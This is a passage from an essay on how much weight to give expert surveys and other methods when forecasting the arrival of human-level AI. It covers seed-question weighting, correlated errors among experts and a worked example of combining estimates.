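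Even the number of breaks depends on how one groups the models. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled only once, but someone who looked only at whichever company was ahead could count two doublings and conclude that AI was improving four times as fast as before. Anyone who expected a third doubling because of those two would be extrapolating from the fact that a different company had taken the lead.

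### Checking predictions along the way

A forecaster can also make interim predictions, which can be checked long before human-level AI arrives. Armstrong and colleagues gave whole brain emulation as an example, because its supporters say what scanning and computing should achieve in the near and medium term. If those steps come late, the final date should probably be later too.

They also examined predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published many about technology with specific dates. Volunteers graded the predictions and found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Interim predictions evidently need a grader other than the forecaster, because people who grade themselves can learn the wrong thing even from plenty of results.

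Practice also requires many questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that anyone with the resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. With fewer questions, luck has too much influence on the ranking. An AI researcher who answers five questions a year would need twenty years to build a record of that size, and by then the earliest answers would be about obsolete technology.

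Atanasov and Himmelstein also review ways to judge forecasters without waiting years for questions to resolve. One is to score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's combined forecast. This works if the group is roughly right, but it would have rewarded forecasters for sharing the group's underestimate of AI progress since 2021. Other measures include how often people update their forecasts and how well they do on reasoning tests. Measures of expertise, such as degrees and publications, generally had the weakest relationship with forecasting skill among the five kinds of measures they compared.

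Talking to other experts may help more quickly. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in which 123 people from medicine, ecology and related fields answered factual questions from their own areas. Participants then saw one another's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again. Average accuracy improved substantially in every workshop. But the questions already had answers, and somebody in the room often knew something relevant. Forecasters discussing when human-level AI will arrive can share their reasons, but none of them can already know the answer.

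### Weighting experts by test questions

Burgman and colleagues also asked the participants to rate one another's expertise. People agreed closely about who the best experts were, even after introductions of about a minute each, but their ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of the correlations between the two was statistically significant. The groups had only 13 to 25 members and answered five to ten questions each, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The higher-rated experts also did slightly better after discussion in five of the six workshops.

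If reputation is a weak guide, analysts can test the experts instead. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, which he calls the classical model. The analyst mixes the questions of real interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, or which will be known soon. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

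With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest number. An expert's calibration score is the chance, according to a standard statistical test, that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch with these counts at least as large as theirs. An overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. With only ten questions and counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the same degree of overconfidence gives a score of about 0.10, which is much weaker evidence of poor calibration.

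The analyst multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted group the best score. In one study with eight experts and 23 seed questions, six experts got no weight and the other two got 77% and 23%.

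Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reviews tests of whether weighting experts by performance beats weighting them equally. The largest, by Eggstaff and colleagues, set the weights using some of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance did better in 45 of 62 studies, and its combined score for calibration and narrowness was on average about two and a half times as high. In earlier work, one researcher found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference.

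Cooke objects that those two analyses removed one seed question at a time and then tested the method on it. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test, so the method looks worse than it is. The objection is fair, though Cooke invented the method. A bigger limitation for AI timelines is that most of this evidence comes from seed questions, because in most of the studies the answers to the questions of real interest won't be known in time to check the experts' judgments.

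To use the classical model on AI timelines, an organiser would need the following:

- About ten seed questions at the very least. Cooke calculates that with five, a severely overconfident expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one, and with ten the chance is still 14%.
- Questions that don't all depend on the same surprise. Ten benchmark scores from one year may amount to only two or three separate tests.
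- The same people answering both the seed questions and the question about human-level AI, with ranges for each.
- Some evidence that being good at the seed questions goes with being good at the date.

The first three can be met with effort. Surveys already collect ranges from AI researchers, and benchmarks, revenue and electricity use could supply the seed questions. The fourth is missing. In the 2025 benchmark survey, seed scores would have given people who expected human-level AI early about the same weight as people who expected it later.

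The weights can also be unstable. In the study of eight experts, removing one seed question lowered the leading expert's weight from 77% to 41%, and removing a different one raised it to 100%. Suppose the only two experts with any weight had been forecasting whether human-level AI would arrive by 2040, and the leading expert gave it an 80% chance while the other gave it 20%. The combined forecast would be 66% with all the seed questions, 45% without the first and 80% without the second. A government using the forecast could therefore make very different plans because of one seed question on another subject.

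### From the parts to human-level AI

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave it uncertain what future models will be able to do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the pace since February 2026, or around three years at the earlier pace. A perfect forecast of the loss would settle which of these is right, but not what a model at 0.69 will be able to do or what "transformative" will turn out to mean.

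Nobody has a good record on that second question. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The relationship also changes over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same loss and found that newer ones were more capable. At a fixed loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall. A table that matched losses to abilities in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026.

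The other methods leave the same gap. A forecaster who multiplies three estimates of computation still has to judge whether that much computation is enough. An expert who earns a high weight on ten seed questions may not know how benchmark scores relate to everything people do at work.

Forecasters could practise on smaller versions of this link. Before a company releases a model, they could use its loss and benchmark scores to predict which jobs it will be able to do, including jobs that no benchmark covers, and independent graders could then check the predictions. After twenty or thirty releases, they would know whether anyone is good at predicting abilities from measurements, a step on which they now get no feedback. But the last step, from the jobs that AI has already learned to the ones it hasn't, may be harder than the others, and forecasters wouldn't know whether it was until somebody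 had built a human-level AI.

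## How much weight should an expert survey get?

Armstrong wrote in 2012 that using expert opinion to establish AI timelines is "nearly worthless". Others accept much of his argument but still use surveys, either as one weak input among several or because they have nothing better. They disagree about deference, which means moving one's estimate toward someone else's because of who holds it, regardless of their reasons.

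### Four positions

Part of the case for giving surveys almost no weight is that experts disagree. People trust experts because training and experience should lead them to the right answer. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if others with the same training conclude the opposite, the conclusions can't come from the training, and that outsiders have no special skill at choosing between experts. Like the spread of the dates, this is a better reason to distrust one researcher's date than to distrust the average of many.

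*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) takes a milder version of this view. It rates specific dates for AGI as "low" in robustness, mainly because nobody has a track record of predicting it. However, it also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions look like those of non-experts, which Grace had traced to a misread column ten years earlier.

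In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) gave surveys a little weight. He concluded that people knew very little about when human-level AI would arrive. But he thought experts' judgments provided some information, because experts could have widely agreed that it was at least a century away, and they hadn't. This assumes that researchers could have recognised a century-long problem, which Shanteau's table gives some reason to doubt. Muehlhauser's own 70% range was 10 to 120 years, though he said that if he forgot this answer and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90.

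In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on arguments and models to estimate when AI would be powerful enough to transform society. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and he pointed out that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on all of it. He compared relying only on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know something relevant, but forecasting is a different activity from building things.

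Karnofsky instead used a set of technical reports, many of them from his own organisation. Economists reviewed the report on economic growth, and machine learning researchers reviewed the one on the cost of training a very large model. This is a sensible use of fractionated expertise, since each reviewer judged something close to their own work. There is also some evidence for preferring models. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Mullins, the most exhaustive he had seen, which suggests that trend analysis usually predicts technology better than expert judgment does. But someone still had to turn the reports into a date, and Karnofsky did that himself. He estimated about a 50% chance by 2060, the same figure his summary gives for the expert survey.

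AI Impacts defends surveys on the grounds that nothing better is available. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about the future. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. It also warns that the forecasts are rough, and that the best response to them is often more careful analysis. This is a good argument for consulting surveys rather than nothing, but a planner can also consult models or a rule of thumb.

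Many people combine these positions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours (since updated), compares five groups, from the heads of AI companies to superforecasters. Todd finds serious weaknesses in all five and gives each some weight, but he prefers to reason directly from the evidence. He argues that if 30% of experts said an aircraft was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, nobody should conclude from the lack of consensus that it was safe.

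Comparing AI researchers to aircraft engineers overstates the researchers' reliability, because the engineers get plenty of feedback and work with well-tested theories. A warning from 30% of the engineers would be much better evidence than a prediction of AGI by 2030 from 30% of AI researchers. But even poor evidence can justify precautions when a mistake would do great harm.

### The critic has the same problem

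Suppose an investor named Elena expects, in autumn 2023, that human-level AI will arrive in 10 years. She reads about Shanteau's table and a survey in which researchers expect it in 24 years. She decides that researchers have no basis for skill at forecasting AI timelines, and keeps her own estimate.

But Elena has never had feedback on a prediction of human-level AI either. Armstrong and Sotala write that the problems with expert opinion apply just as well to non-experts, whom nobody had any reason to trust in the first place. The table is therefore a reason to trust everyone's unaided judgment less, including Elena's, and not a reason for her to prefer her own judgment to the experts'.

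Relying on skilled forecasters instead of AI experts doesn't settle the question. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* calls one group of superforecasters' timeline forecasts "pretty weak evidence" because the group made them before ChatGPT, had been very wrong about computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned its reputation on near-term political questions. The RAND report finds no empirical basis for deciding how much forecasting skill should count relative to knowledge of AI.

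Elena may have other good reasons to prefer her own estimate. Most survey respondents answered in a few minutes and had never thought extensively about the subject. If she has spent months on a model whose parts other people can check, that work is a reasonable basis for giving her estimate more weight than theirs. If she has only read a lot of news about AI, the researchers have probably done that too.

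She could also use a simple rule instead of trusting anyone's judgment. *Semi-informative Priors*, one of Karnofsky's sources, bases its forecast only on how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how much they have invested, and their lack of success so far. Its central estimates were an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These are much lower than the survey's, but only because of the rule it uses. Someone who distrusted experts and extrapolated a steep trend instead would get early dates.

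The case against experts doesn't favour late dates over early ones. Armstrong and Sotala wanted people to be much more uncertain, and extra uncertainty goes in both directions. Suppose a planner starts with the survey's 24 years and a typical error of 1 in the natural logarithm. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, doubling the typical error has these effects:

| Typical error | Chance within 5 years | Median | Chance of more than 100 years |
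|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a factor of 2.7) | 6% | 24 years | 8% |
| 2 (a factor of 7.4) | 22% | 24 years | 24% |

A planner who decides that experts are unreliable should therefore worry more about the next five years and also allow for a much longer wait.

In practice, people often discount the experts they disagree with. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the survey's specific numbers and treats AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, cited the same survey to argue against people who expect AI soon, and offered a $10,000 bet that superintelligent AI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2028. A reader replied that the respondents didn't sound like experts, because at least a quarter of them seemed to think full automation by 2103 was 100% certain. Grilo agreed that they were probably overconfident. One test of whether people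 are applying the argument fairly is whether they have also widened the range around their own date.

### A worked example

Elena can combine her 10 years with the survey's 24 by averaging their logarithms, weighting each by one over its typical error squared. If both have an error of 1, each gets half the weight, and the result is √(10 × 24) ≈ 15.5 years. If the survey's error is 2, its weight is 1/4 against her 1, which is a fifth of the total. The combined estimate is then

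exp(0.8 × ln 10 + 0.2 × ln 24) ≈ 11.9 years

| Elena's error | Survey's error | Weight on the survey | Combined estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 15.5 years | 6 to 38 years |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 11.9 years | 4 to 37 years |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 15.5 years | 3 to 95 years |

If Elena applies Shanteau's table only to the researchers, she gets 11.9 years. If she also applies it to herself, both errors double, the weights return to one half each, and her estimate goes back to 15.5 years with a much wider range.

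Her choice of weights also matters less than the uncertainty in the forecasts. Reducing the survey's weight from a half to a fifth moves her date from about 2039 to 2035, while every range in the table covers more than 30 years. Some decisions don't depend on that difference. The RAND report recommends investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as in a government's ability to evaluate AI systems. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety rules, make sense only if the wait is short, so the weights could matter for those.

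The calculation assumes that Elena's error and the survey's are independent, but they may not be, since she probably got many of her ideas from AI researchers. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the survey's is twice as large as hers, the best weight for the survey falls from a fifth to zero. If the errors are equally large, the survey keeps half the weight, but combining the estimates reduces her typical error only to 87% of its original size, instead of 71%. Muehlhauser noticed a similar problem in 2015. Expert opinion agreed closely with simple projections of computer hardware, but those projections had been well known for years and might have shaped what the experts thought.

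Even so, Elena would usually gain more by asking other people than by asking herself again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites Vul and Pashler's finding that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's.

### How many independent opinions are there?

The 2,778 researchers get no more weight here than one investor because errors that they share don't cancel out. They would deserve far more weight if their errors were independent.

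Suppose each answer has an error with variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n answers is then

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent answers, r is zero and the variance is simply v/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) defines the effective number of answers as the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

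The correction comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish described it in 1965. Here are the results for three sizes of survey:

| Respondents | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 22.7 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| 170 | 63.2 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 96.6 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey are worth about ten independent opinions if r is 0.1 and two if r is 0.5. Only 1,714 answers went into the forecast of when AI could do every task, but this barely changes the result. As the number of respondents grows, the number of independent opinions they are worth approaches but never exceeds 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit when experts give probabilities.

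Müller and Bostrom's poll had 170 respondents, including 29 of the most cited AI researchers. Muehlhauser considered those 29 the best sample available in 2015, because other surveys had mostly asked enthusiasts, people outside AI, or people who weren't chosen by an objective standard. If r is 0.1, the much larger 2023 survey is worth only 2.4 more independent opinions than those 29 responses. A small survey of well-chosen people may therefore be worth more than a very large one.

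Nobody has measured r for predictions of human-level AI, and it can't be estimated from the spread of the answers, because a shared error moves all of them together. But each value of r implies a size for the shared error relative to the individual errors. If r is 0.1, the shared error is typically a third as large as the individual errors, and if r is 0.5, they are equally large. If individual errors are typically 1 on the logarithmic scale, the average of a huge survey would be off by a factor of about 1.4 when r is 0.1 and 2.7 when r is 0.5. Elena's harsh view of the survey, with a shared error of 2 on that scale, would require an r of 0.8.

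The correlation between experts' errors is unlikely to be near zero, because a change of wording moves everyone's dates so far. The RAND report warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Published predictions have the same problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

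80,000 Hours reports that all five groups of forecasters it covers have shortened their timelines in recent years. RAND rates the direction of this change as highly robust because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. But all the forecasters saw the same products come out. If they all overreacted to ChatGPT, or had all underestimated language models beforehand, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three or five independent ones.

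More discussion among the same people might not help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that social influence brought people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate. Asking people who make different mistakes would probably help more. If two large groups each have an r of 0.5 but one group's errors are unrelated to the other's, each group is worth two opinions and together they are worth four. RAND recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, among others.

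The formula applies to averages, and other ways of combining answers can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives an example in which group members sometimes copy a common vote and otherwise vote independently. Adding members keeps improving the majority's response even after the effective number has almost stopped growing. But AI Impacts averages its respondents' probabilities, so the formula is a reasonable guide to its survey. The survey is still worth considering, because ten independent opinions are much better than one.

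### What AI researchers may know

Researchers know a lot about current methods, where experiments get stuck, and what their own labs plan to try next. Some survey questions draw on this knowledge much more directly than a question about human-level AI does, so they deserve more weight.

| Survey question | What researchers may know | How much weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| How far has your own area come? | Its methods and unsolved problems | Fairly high for the state of the area, low for a projected date |
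| What could enable or block AGI by 2040? | Bottlenecks that outsiders overlook | High as a list of things to investigate |
| What will the best score on a benchmark be next year? | Methods and models in development | Moderate |
| When will AI do a particular narrow task? | How current systems fail at it | Moderate for near dates, low for distant ones |
| When will AI do every task or occupation? | Little outside their own area | Low |
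| How much will AI affect society by 2040? | Little about laws, customers and other industries | Low |

In one survey wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the date of AGI, obstacles to AGI, progress on METR's benchmark and AI's effect on society. A reader can therefore use the answers about obstacles without accepting the forecast date.

Even on the questions closest to their work, researchers' answers need checking. According to 80,000 Hours, those surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could perhaps already do it at the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that programming forecasts from late 2025 were also too low.

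Researchers also gave surprising answers about their own job. In the 2023 survey, the median chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2033 was 5%, although the forecast chance that AI could do every task reached 25% in the early 2030s. According to AI Impacts, about a tenth of those who saw the question about AI researchers skipped it, a higher share than for any other standard question.

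80,000 Hours notes that the heads of AI companies can see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they also want to raise money and promote their work. It's safer to ask them what a model in training can already do than when AGI will arrive. Even if they answer accurately, Epoch AI's comparison of early and late forecasters suggests that a good record on near-term questions doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

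Another approach is to use experts' reasons and ignore their numbers. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, doubted that experts were calibrated well enough to give informative dates, but valued the summaries of why they disagreed. Readers can check reasons: if a chip designer says memory will limit AI before processing speed does, an outsider can look for evidence.

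However, the reasons forecasters give may have little to do with their dates. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster explained enough for someone who disagreed to tell which number they disputed. In conversation he sometimes seemed to change a person's mind about part of a forecast, such as how to interpret past failures, but the person's date rarely moved. He suspected the same might be true of him. If dates depend so little on reasons, an expert's good reason is still useful evidence, but it doesn't make the expert's date more believable.

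### Claims about how AI would behave

Armstrong thought that claims about how AI would behave were much more reliable than claims about when it would arrive. His example was Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives", which argued that AI systems in general would tend to behave in certain potentially dangerous ways. Armstrong said that such results depend much more on arguments than on expertise. So although he had no idea when AI would arrive, he was fairly confident that it would be very risky.

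He compared this to the iPhone. People had failed to predict when such a device would appear, but the laws of economics still applied to it, and competitors copied it. Similarly, one might know something about how human-level AI will behave without knowing when it will arrive.

An obvious objection is that somebody has to judge whether the argument is sound, and in 2012 nobody could get feedback on that judgment either. Economists had watched thousands of products before the iPhone, but nobody had observed a human-level AI. A small mistake in an early assumption could also make the conclusion wrong, however carefully people had checked the later steps. Armstrong and Sotala themselves complained that AI predictions in general, not just dates, lacked empirical evidence.

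Armstrong's distinction is still useful. A critic can examine an argument step by step, but a date from intuition has no steps to examine. An argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, so distrust of experts is no reason to reject it. Laying out the steps makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make them less likely. The distinction applies equally to timelines, since a date that follows from an explicit model can also be inspected. A researcher's unexplained feeling that AI will be dangerous deserves no more trust than an unexplained date.
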